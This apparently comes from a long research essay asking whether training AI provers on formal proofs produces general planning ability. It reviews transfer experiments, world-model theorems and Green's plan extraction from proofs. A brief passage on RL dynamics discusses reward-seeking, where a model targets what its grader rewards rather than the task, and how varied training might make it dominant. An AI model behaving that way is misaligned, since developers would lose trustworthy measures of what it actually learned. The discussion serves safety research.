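The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done this alone. He credits Alpöge with guiding the whole process over months. The letter supports him on the choice of approach, which is probably the hardest long-range planning in the project, but less so on the later stages, where Claude was working beyond Alpöge's expertise.

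Comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed. Claude failed in August when it was given encouragement and succeeded in November with help from Alpöge, an expert mathematician, but too much else changed in between. For example, Alpöge could build on OpenAI's new technique. Nobody has reported repeating the November attempt without Alpöge.

### The order in which the abilities arrived

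Claude's history doesn't test the worry that a prover might become excellent at proofs and then develop general ability, because Claude's abilities came in the opposite order. It could hold a conversation, write software and direct other agents before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, just as people develop general abilities before they do outstanding mathematics.

It also doesn't show that a strong prover must be general. AI companies put most of their effort into general models because they can sell them for many purposes, so the strongest prover was likely to be a general model even if a specialized one could have done the job. This is the same selection effect as before, produced by the market instead of evolution. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong prover must be general, and that if this were false, a general model would still have had an 80% chance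 of proving the hypothesis first. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which raises the 50% to only 56%. The 80% is a guess, but any high figure gives a small change. If a large, well-funded attempt with a specialized prover failed on problems this difficult, that would be stronger evidence that a prover must be general.

No catastrophe has followed the proof, which fits both Ngo's expectation and Yudkowsky's concession that theorem proving would become dangerous later than other skills. But the reassuring part of that concession was about a shallow pattern-recognizer with a separate search program. Claude isn't built that way and is much closer to the profitable, broadly skilled systems that worried Yudkowsky more.

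Marcus, by contrast, notes that Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library that hundreds or even thousands of people built over several years and that is of little use in medicine or business. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison fits Lean and Mathlib but not Claude, which is not limited to mathematics as Deep Blue was to chess. Marcus's stronger point is that other fields have nothing like Lean to check each step, so success in mathematics is a poor predictor of success there.

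Williams also raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz reports a small example. Someone asked a version of Claude how likely this level of effort was to succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It missed the most useful clue, that a person might be asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters did badly too, since the forecast on Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement. But noticing why someone asks a question is an ordinary social skill that great mathematical ability evidently didn't guarantee.

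In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a mathematical AI's skill might extend to other tasks. The proof alarmed him for a different reason. In the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This argument doesn't require skill at proving theorems to carry over, because developers could train a system directly on each new task if they had a reliable test for it. Even a prover skilled only at mathematics would therefore be a sign of what the same methods could produce in other fields.

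## Experiments on whether mathematical training improves planning elsewhere

If proving theorems and planning in general use the same skills, a model trained on proofs should get better at planning tasks unrelated to mathematics. Experimenters can test this without knowing how the skills work inside the model.

A strong experiment would train two identical copies of a language model for the same length of time. One would train only on formal proofs, earning a reward whenever the kernel accepted a proof. The other would train on something that needs no planning, such as answering factual questions in a fixed format. Both would then take the same planning tests, such as scheduling deliveries or organizing repairs to a building. If the copy trained on proofs did better, and other kinds of model showed the same difference, the proofs would be the likely cause. The second copy needs training too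 because almost any practice can teach a model to finish its answers and put them in the format a test requires, which raises its scores without improving its planning.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether mathematical training improves planning elsewhere. Specialized provers like AlphaProof and NanoProof can't be tested on other kinds of planning because they can only write tactics. The closest studies train general language models on mathematics problems written in ordinary language, either by rewarding solutions with correct final answers or by having the models imitate them, and then test the models on other subjects.

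### Planning scores before and after training

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on the same mathematics problems. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for each correct answer. The other was imitation, in which it learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model.

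The planning test was ACPBench, which asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about planning problems, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation. Qwen's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with reinforcement learning, and slightly more with imitation, to 68.6% or 69.3% depending on the style of the solutions it copied.

The starting score behind these large gains is suspiciously low. Random guessing would get at least a quarter of such questions right, so the untrained model probably gave many answers that the grading program couldn't read. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model and measured 54.3%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 66.1%, a gain of about 12 points instead of 55.

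The low starting score also inflates the main measure that Huan and colleagues use, the transferability index, which is a model's average relative improvement on other tasks divided by its average relative improvement in mathematics. They report an index of 79.6% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks. If the starting score on ACPBench were 54.3% and every other score stayed the same, the index would be about 14%.

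The paper's evidence that imitation can harm performance is stronger. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, Qwen's average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell below 30% with imitation.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theoretical reason for imitation and reinforcement learning to differ. They treat planning as finding a path through a network. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, each arrangement is a point in the network and each legal move is a link. In their simplified model, a planner trained by imitation memorizes how often each next step followed a given position and target in the examples, but doesn't learn to join two familiar paths into a new one. With reinforcement learning,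 it generates new paths and learns from those that work. But they trained their models on path-finding itself, so the result is about learning to plan from planning problems, not from mathematics.

### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

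| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| ACPBench (questions about plans) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| BoxNet (writing plans), 1 attempt | 3.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| BoxNet, 1,024 attempts | 34.0 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

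Qwen got better at answering questions about plans (ACPBench) and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. In the main comparison, their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 non-mathematical tests, although some of the changes were tiny. The effect of mathematical training on planning therefore depends on the model. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the training, so it had less to transfer, but this doesn't explain why its ACPBench score fell.

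After training on mathematics problems, Qwen gained 42 points on CoQA and Gemma gained 26, although such problems give a model little practice at discussing a passage of text. The training probably changed how the models present their answers, which could also explain some of Qwen's gain on ACPBench. A comparison with a trained twin is therefore necessary.

BoxNet is closer to real planning because the model has to write the plan itself. The model directs robot arms on a grid, where each arm can reach only the boxes in its own square. The arms have to pass each colored box from square to square until it reaches the target of the same color, and the model must list every move. Qwen succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts after training, up from 3.8%. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 51% of the puzzles at least once, up from 34%.

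This is perhaps the best evidence that mathematical training can improve planning elsewhere, since the training problems had nothing to do with moving boxes. However, the gain is modest. The trained model solved only 9.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt, and the untrained model reached the same rate with four attempts at each puzzle.

### Which subjects benefit

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, examined which subjects benefit from reinforcement learning. They compared 18 existing models with their versions before this training, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and specialist subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models improved by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

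The 18 models had been trained in many different ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems, a second on the same number of programming problems, and a third on the same number of specialist-knowledge problems. The copy trained on mathematics got better at mathematics and programming but worse at the specialist subjects. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects grew during training, then leveled off. With a different starting model, training on mathematics produced a small overall gain of 1.4 points in the other subjects, so the losses are not inevitable.

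Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between subjects with similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal or medical question may require weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence. They did not test planning, but the same distinction applies to it. Finding the shortest delivery route resembles programming, while persuading a reluctant supplier to deliver early is more like law or medicine, and closer to the kind of planning that worries safety researchers.

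Transfer in the other direction was more promising. The copy trained on specialist subjects improved at mathematics, even though it got worse at the specialist tests. In a small way, this resembles the history of people and of Claude, who had broad abilities before they did outstanding mathematics.

### New strategies or a new mix of old ones

A model that plans better after training may have learned a new way to plan, or it may be using one it already had more often. Cheng and colleagues developed a theory of the second possibility. In it, a model faced with a problem first picks a strategy from a fixed collection and then carries it out. Training favors the strategies that solve the most training problems, giving more weight to problems that resemble the new one. If training continues to its theoretical limit, the model keeps only the favored strategies, in the same proportions as before:

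```
chance of picking a strategy that works, after training
  = P(favored and works) / P(favored)
```

Both probabilities on the right are from before training. The invented example below shows how the same training can help one model and harm another. Two models face a puzzle that they can solve by working backward from the goal or by trying every possibility. Their mathematics training has favored working backward and writing equations.

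| Strategy | Works here? | Favored? | Model 1 before | Model 1 after | Model 2 before | Model 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work backward | yes | yes | 20% | 67% | 5% | 10% |
| Search everything | yes | no | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Write equations | no | yes | 10% | 33% | 45% | 90% |
| Guess | no | no | 60% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| **Picks one that works** | | | **30%** | **67%** | **30%** | **10%** |

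The models start out equally good at this puzzle, but Model 1 is more likely to work backward than to write equations, so training helps it. Model 2 is more likely to write equations, so it gets worse. On a puzzle that only an exhaustive search could solve, both models' scores would fall to zero. Differences like these could explain why Qwen and Gemma changed in opposite directions, but nobody has measured Qwen's and Gemma's strategies.

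Reweighting could even explain why Qwen solved BoxNet puzzles that it had failed 1,024 times before training. Suppose the model uses a successful strategy once in 10,000 attempts. It then has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle within 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, without teaching the model anything new, the chance rises to 64%.

The researchers tested whether training shifts strategies by comparing Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 solutions per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the solutions after training used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier ones. Some of these strategies may be new, while others may just have been rare before, since a strategy used 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in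 16 solutions. The theory can't be used to distinguish new strategies from rare ones because it assumes a fixed set of strategies.

Whether training on proofs creates new planning strategies or brings out previously rare ones matters more for a specialized prover than for a general model. If training mostly brings out strategies that a general model learned from human writing, a prover trained only on Lean would have none to bring out. For a general model, the distinction makes little practical difference, because the model now uses the strategy either way.

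### A stopping rule that moved from mathematics to text games

Planning also includes deciding how much effort to put in. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether this ability transfers. Its system, BELT, decides when a language model should stop thinking and answer, a form of metareasoning. The language model is frozen, so its parameters don't change. A much smaller network, the probe, reads the model's internal activity as it thinks.

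The researchers trained the probe on mathematics. They interrupted the language model at regular points, made it answer, and recorded whether it was right. The probe learned to predict four things:

- whether an answer given now would be right
- whether the answer would be right if the model thought until it stopped by itself
- whether a right answer would be available at any later point
- whether the current answer would match the final one

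A simple formula turns the probe's output into a decision to stop or continue, given a price for each token of thinking. If the only choices were to stop now or think to the end, continuing would be worthwhile when

```
P(right at the end) − P(right now) > price × tokens still to come
```

For example, with a penalty of 0.00002 per token, using 5,000 more tokens offsets a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. A model with a 60% chance of being right now should continue if those tokens would raise its chance to 75%, but not if they would raise it only to 65%. BELT's actual formula also allows for stopping partway through.

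On mathematics tests outside its training sets, BELT cut the tokens used by OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, by 51% without reducing accuracy. The researchers then applied the same probe and formula to two text games. In ALFWorld, a player does household chores by typing commands, and in ScienceWorld, a player carries out simple science experiments. The researchers changed only the stopping thresholds, which they chose using separate games, based on how much thinking each threshold would save and not on whether the player succeeded.

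Thinking helped OLMo in ALFWorld, where it completed 33.6% of the games when it could think before each action and 4.5% when it couldn't. BELT's best version saved 20% of the tokens with no drop in the success rate, or 45% with a drop of five percentage points. BELT's benefit in ALFWorld is uncertain, though, because the 20% saving has a margin of error of about 19 points and another version couldn't save any tokens without lowering the success rate.

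In ScienceWorld, every version saved 85% of the tokens without lowering the average score of 21.4 out of 100. OLMo seems to have been thinking far too much in that game, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The score rose to about 27 when either BELT or a rival stopping rule, also trained on mathematics, removed 60% of the tokens. Stopping early helped so much in ScienceWorld that a rule could do well without choosing its stopping points carefully.

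BELT transferred a monitor of the model's thinking between subjects. It gave OLMo no new ability to find a plan, and OLMo still chose every action. LEVER's cost predictions apply only to proofs, whereas BELT's estimates come from signs inside the language model that further thinking won't help. These signs are apparently similar enough in mathematics and household chores for one probe to detect them in both. A general model's operators might therefore reuse this part of effort allocation widely, but they would still need other ways to choose subgoals, return to an earlier plan, or judge whether an action is safe to try.

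### How much variety the training needs

How varied training is may affect whether it finds general methods, as Yudkowsky expects it to. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments.

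They worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward instead of learning each task for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simpler mathematical model, makes the same prediction. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. One reader commented on the post that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking rewards. The same could be true of good planning habits, such as starting with the part most likely to fail.

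Training in varied environments gives general strategies more practice than tricks that work in only one environment. If 10,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 environments, such a trick gets 100 rounds of practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000. If all the rounds take place in one environment, a trick that works there gets as much practice as the general strategy.

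A prover working in Lean meets goals from algebra, geometry and number theory, so the prediction implies that training should favor methods that work across mathematics. But the rules never change and the prover can always undo a step without penalty, so a habit that depends on these conditions, such as trying anything to see what happens, gets as much practice as one that would also work in an office. If the prediction is right, training on one formal game should produce general mathematical skill more readily than general planning skill, and training one model on proofs, software and office work should produce more transfer.

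A comparison by Cheng and colleagues fits the idea that more varied training helps. They trained Qwen on mathematics problems, with and without 5,000 added programming problems, for the same number of steps. With the programming problems, it scored 72.1% on ACPBench instead of 66.1% and solved 67% of the BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 attempts instead of 51%, but its tool-use score was two points lower. The gains may have come from what programming teaches rather than from the added variety.

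### Great mathematics and ordinary work

The strongest general models have had far more varied training than Qwen or Gemma, and some of them produce important new mathematics. If mathematical skill brought general planning skill with it, these models should also be good at ordinary professional work.

The research group Epoch AI tests this with tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks require a model to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch applies the standards it expects of human work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models tested in November met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about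 the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A prover that relied on its first attempt would prove very little, but in Lean an error message often shows that an attempt has failed. A model gets no similar signal when its research plan is dull, and the models in this test also preferred their own output to better human work.

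An earlier pair of models offers a rough check on whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at other work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but puts it behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two models tied at 65% on the staff tasks. The lead in mathematics evidently didn't produce a lead in either kind of work. This is weak evidence about the effect of mathematical training, because the companies trained the two models differently in many other ways.

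The models can have considerable planning skill and still fall short of a professional standard on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so it met most of what the graders were looking for, and the best score a month earlier was 65%.

### The distance from these experiments to a strong prover

All the transfer experiments above used informal mathematics, which may be a poor substitute for formal proof. *MA-LoT* (2025) describes training a specialized prover on reasoning in ordinary language, which barely improved its success at writing Lean proofs. Clear gains came only after it also trained on new Lean examples. If skill at informal mathematics transfers so weakly to formal proofs of similar statements, the effects of informal training on planning may be a poor guide to the effects of formal training. Formal training could transfer less because it is narrower, or more because it rewards a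 model only when every step is right, while the experiments with Qwen and Gemma rewarded any solution with the right final answer.

The controlled experiments also used small models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and a much larger model might learn more general methods from the same problems. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this among existing models with up to 32 billion parameters, where greater size increased gains in the training subject more than gains elsewhere. The effect of longer training is also uncertain. When Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the computation, Qwen's earlier progress predicted its further progress well in mathematics but less reliably in planning and programming.

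The planning tests also resemble theorem proving. BoxNet has exact rules, every move has a predictable result, and a program can check the finished plan. A gain on BoxNet is therefore evidence that skill can transfer from one formal task to another, and it supports the claim that planning is a general skill. But BoxNet doesn't test planning where the rules are unknown or people might respond unexpectedly. The text games hide more from the player, but a failed game harms nobody and the player can start again.

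Finally, every model in these experiments was trained on a large amount of human writing before its mathematics training, so it already had knowledge of everyday things such as boxes, kitchens and delivery schedules. The decisive experiment would have the same limitation, because a model has to be able to interpret a planning test to take it. Comparing the two copies would measure how much formal proofs add to a model with this background, but not how well a prover trained only on proofs could plan.

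## The reply that a prover has no model of the world

A prover's predictions are about proof states and don't help it predict, for example, how a supplier will respond to a higher price. According to the reply, a prover therefore can't plan in the world, however well it plans in Lean.

The reply claims that planning requires a model of the environment where the plan will run, and that provers have a model of only one environment, Lean. A theorem from 2025 supports the first claim. Whether the second is true of a particular prover depends on what it learned in training.

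### The theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that reliably reaches many-step goals in an environment must encode an accurate model of that environment. They describe an environment by its states, actions and transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. In their paper, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

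The theorem uses two measures of an agent's skill. Goal depth is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. "Go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. If a goal offers alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

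Suppose an agent keeps to failure rate δ on every goal up to depth n. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate any transition probability with an error of at most

```
√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )
```

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.8)), or about 0.11, at depth 51. At depth 201 it is about 0.06. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model. This applies even to an agent that fails often, since a failure rate of 0.9 gives a bound of about 0.11 at depth 401.

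The bound is weak for rare events. If a result has a 1% chance, the estimate at depth 51 could be wrong by 2.2 percentage points, more than twice that chance. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that an action occasionally destroys a company's records.

### How choices reveal a model

The proof offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter gives the robot a choice for the next 100 pushes. It can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most k times, or press a blue button and then try to have it open more than k times. The button it presses shows which result it is betting on.

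When k is 0, "more than k" is almost certain, so a good agent presses blue. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches to red. The best agent switches at 30, the first value for which "at most k" is the more likely result. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 can bet on the less likely result only when the two chances are close, so it switches at 29, 30 or 31. This goal has a depth of 201, because each of the 100 pushes takes two steps, returning to the door and getting the stated result, and pressing the button takes one more.

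Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had built an explicit model of the environment into these agents, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without one will acquire it. The theorem also does not establish that an agent uses the encoded model to plan.

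### Short-sighted agents, chance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that an agent needs no model of the world if all its goals are about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so we can't infer from its choices how likely those effects are.

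A prover succeeds only when it finishes the whole proof, which may be many tactics after the current one. It therefore isn't short-sighted in this sense, even if its network picks each tactic from learned patterns alone.

The main theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Its result requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent could toss a coin between two alternatives and still do at least half as well as the best possible agent. The table compares the bounds for a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2.

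| Goal depth | Agent that never chooses at random | Agent that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 201 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The new result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the state it needs. The only decision that matters is which alternative to bet on. To make it, the agent must know the transition probability, even if it never finds out whether the bet succeeded.

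Cifuentes points out that this depends on defining goals by the true state of the environment. If goals are defined by what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know anything about the environment beyond its observations. A prover has goals of this second kind, because it succeeds when Lean reports that no goals remain. It therefore needs no model of the computer that runs Lean or of the people who will use the proof.

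### What skill in Lean implies

The theorem connects competence in an environment to a model of that environment. Skill in Lean therefore implies at most a model of Lean. Such a model would include how `constructor` changes a goal, but not how a bank responds to a forged letter.

This doesn't prove that a prover has no model of the world, because a system can contain information it doesn't need to succeed. But the theorem still supports the reply by showing that an agent whose choices encode no accurate model of the world can't reliably reach goals there that take many steps, however good it is at proving theorems.

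Even the conclusion that skill in Lean implies a model of Lean doesn't follow directly from the theorem, which requires a finite number of states and actions. A prover could meet infinitely many statements and invent infinitely many lemmas. Length limits, such as NanoProof's 24 tokens per tactic, can solve that problem.

The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, because the experimenter's procedure repeatedly returns the agent to the same state. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) explains that Lean tactics generally cannot be reversed, because they can discard information. No tactic leads out of a finished proof either. But a search program can restart from the theorem it is trying to prove. If restarting counts as an action, all the proof states that the prover can reach from that theorem are reachable from one another.

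A more serious mismatch is that the theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals. A prover always has the same target, an empty list of goals, and a new theorem only changes its starting point. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved that the optimal policy of an agent with a single fixed reward contains exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to record the agent's action in each state. A full model would need 1,900 separate probabilities.

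The exact figure doesn't apply to Lean because Harwood and colleagues assume that all possible environments are equally likely, which gives zero probability to environments like Lean, where each action has only one possible result. But their proof shows that an agent can be perfect at one goal while encoding little else about its surroundings.

Real agents also have uneven skills. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that an imperfect agent with no memory of earlier steps will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead guarantee that an agent that does well on goals that depend on a particular transition has an accurate model of that transition. A prover could therefore have a good model of what tactics do in algebra and a poor one of what they do in topology. Lu and colleagues' procedure for checking a transition requires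 its true probability. Lean can provide this by running the tactic, but nobody can look up the true probability that a supplier will agree to a request.

If a prover met all the theorem's conditions, any failure rate below 1 would imply exact knowledge of what the tactics do, because every transition in Lean has a probability of 0 or 1 and the error bound is therefore zero. But this knowledge could be in Lean instead of the prover's network. The theorem treats everything that produces the choices as one agent, and for AlphaProof and NanoProof that includes Lean. Only a prover that writes whole proofs without feedback would have to contain the knowledge itself.

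Part of the reply still holds, because an agent can't reliably achieve varied, many-step goals without information about how its environment responds to its actions. Proving theorems can teach a system how Lean responds, but none of these results shows that it also teaches the system how banks or suppliers respond.

### Provers that start with knowledge of the world

The reply is strongest for a system trained from scratch only on formal proofs, but few provers fit that description. Even NanoProof, whose network Kripner and Straka trained from scratch, was trained on general text related to mathematics before Lean code and proofs. That text may contain word problems about prices or train times, so NanoProof may have learned a little about the world.

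Many of the strongest provers start as large language models. One version of BFS-Prover-V2, built on Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5, proves 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems. Seed-Prover, also a language model, proves 99.6%, about twice as many as NanoProof. The reply is therefore weakest for some of the best provers. A newer approach, which Yao traces to COPRA, gives a general model access to Lean without further training. COPRA used GPT-4, which had learned about banks, suppliers and much else before it attempted any Lean proofs.

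*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how a language model can learn about the world from text. The model trains by predicting the next word, and much of its training text describes actions and their consequences. To predict the next sentence of a story in which a bank clerk notices a forged signature, for example, the model needs some idea of what clerks do in that situation. Depending on where the text breaks off, this kind of prediction can teach a model what an action leads to, which action caused a change, or which action a person would choose.

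Zhu uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. General language models easily meet this definition, but they may not meet the stricter one used in the theorem. A model could encode that banks often report forgeries but not how likely a particular bank is to do so. Old text also doesn't show whether a company's server is working today.

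These gaps support a weaker reply, that a general model's predictions may be too inaccurate for long plans. But this has nothing to do with proving theorems, and it becomes less reassuring as general models improve. Richens and colleagues note that a system can use an accurate world model to work out good actions for any well-defined objective, without further training on the task. A general model may therefore already have the world model that a prover is said to lack. Training on proofs would then matter mainly for the planning skill it adds, and in the experiments with Qwen and Gemma, mathematical training produced modest and uneven gains.

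Intensive training on proofs may not remove a language model's knowledge of the world. Qwen scored lower after imitation training, but it may only have stopped presenting its answers in the expected way. To be confident that a prover has no model of the world, developers would have to keep such knowledge out from the start.

It is unclear how strong a prover they could build that way. NanoProof's lower score doesn't settle the question, since its training used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models given the same amount of computation. The answer matters for the safety proposals that need a very strong prover, preferably one that knows little about the world.

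### Why science is riskier than mathematics

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that science is riskier than mathematics, partly because scientists form hypotheses about the real world. An AI that does science therefore has to model the world, whereas a prover doesn't, because whether a theorem follows from its assumptions doesn't depend on how the physical world behaves.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could learn to reason about its effects on the world to only a limited degree. Ngo thought it could, and that good science requires much less of this reasoning than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the important thing is which underlying abilities a task needs, not how much it uses them. He compared this to asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine, which would be hardly easier for them to make than a hundred million.

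The theorem gives some support to both Ngo and Yudkowsky. The required accuracy of the model rises gradually with goal depth, as Ngo's view would suggest. But an agent that can reliably carry out even fairly short experiments must already have some model of what it is experimenting on, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point.

Yudkowsky also worried that an AI scientist might come to model itself by accident, especially if doing so was even slightly useful for its work. Ngo thought this unlikely unless training strongly pushed it to. A prover that can only write tactics gets no such push, since knowing that it is a program running on a computer wouldn't help it prove anything.

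Yudkowsky made a remark that is harder to answer with this reply. He suggested that people doing mathematics, perhaps unavoidably, do something similar to scientists who work out hidden causes from what they observe. For example, a mathematician who calculates the first ten terms of a sequence and guesses the rule behind them is doing much the same thing as a physicist with ten measurements. A prover might therefore learn how to form good hypotheses without having any about the world. The reply is about what a prover knows, and is much weaker evidence of how quickly it could learn if given data.

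Richens and colleagues point out that when an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, it has to learn by acting, which it can do only as fast as its environment responds. Suppliers and customers respond far more slowly than Lean. A specialized prover with no knowledge of the world would therefore learn slowly and make costly mistakes, unless somebody wrote a model of the world for it.

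## How a prover given a formal model of the world can make plans

A formal model of the world can be a list of axioms, which are statements that the prover may assume without proof. If the axioms describe what each action does, a proof that a goal is reachable can contain a plan for reaching it. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) showed how to produce plans this way with QA3, a prover at the Stanford Research Institute. The institute was also testing QA3 as a problem solver for a wheeled robot, later known as Shakey.

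### Reading a plan off a proof

Green treated an action as a function that turns one state of the world into the next. Suppose a robot is in a hall, outside a room with a closed door. In Lean, the problem and its solution could look like this:

```
theorem reach_room (State : Type) (start : State)
    (openDoor walkIn : State → State)
    (InHall InRoom DoorOpen : State → Prop)
    (begins : InHall start)
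    (opening : ∀ s, InHall s → DoorOpen (openDoor s))
    (walking : ∀ s, InHall s → DoorOpen s → InRoom (walkIn s))
    (staying : ∀ s, InHall s → InHall (openDoor s)) :
    ∃ s, InRoom s :=
  ⟨walkIn (openDoor start),
    walking _ (staying _ begins) (opening _ begins)⟩
```

The first three lines name the starting state, two actions, and three facts that can be true or false in a state. The next four lines are the axioms: the robot begins in the hall, opening the door from the hall makes it open, walking through an open door puts the robot in the room, and the robot is still in the hall after it opens the door. The goal is to prove that there is a state in which the robot is in the room.

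The proof, in the last two lines, gives the state `walkIn (openDoor start)` and uses the axioms to show that the robot is in the room in that state. Read from the inside out, the expression for the state is the plan to open the door and then walk in. The kernel checks this proof the same way it would check one about prime numbers, and a prover could find it with no information about doors beyond the axioms.

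QA3 found plans using proof by contradiction. It assumed that no state met the goal, and filled in a blank for the answer as the proof progressed. In one of Green's examples, the goal was to get an object from point b to point d by way of c. QA3 first filled in the last action, the push from c to d, and then the push from b to c that had to come before it. When it reached a contradiction, the blank held the whole plan.

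A proof that the goal is reachable doesn't always provide a usable plan. In another example, the robot's first action takes it to either b or c, and nobody knows which. It needs a different second action to reach the goal from each. QA3 could prove that one of two action sequences would reach the goal, but not which one. Green then added axioms for testing the robot's position, so that QA3 could produce a plan with a branch: the robot takes the first action, checks where it is, and chooses the second action accordingly. A plan could also include asking a guide for directions and following them. The axioms still had to describe these possibilities in advance, so they don't remove Soares's worry about experiments with unforeseen results.

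A prover's skill with lemmas is useful in planning too, because a good lemma in a proof can be a good subgoal in a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. QA3 found the seven-move solution for three discs. For four discs, Green suggested saving the three-disc solution as a lemma. The plan is then to move the top three discs aside, move the largest, and move the three back on top of it. With an axiom for induction, the same idea gives a procedure for any number of discs. For 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, but the proof that it works is short. QA3 never ran either of these last two versions.

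### The frame problem

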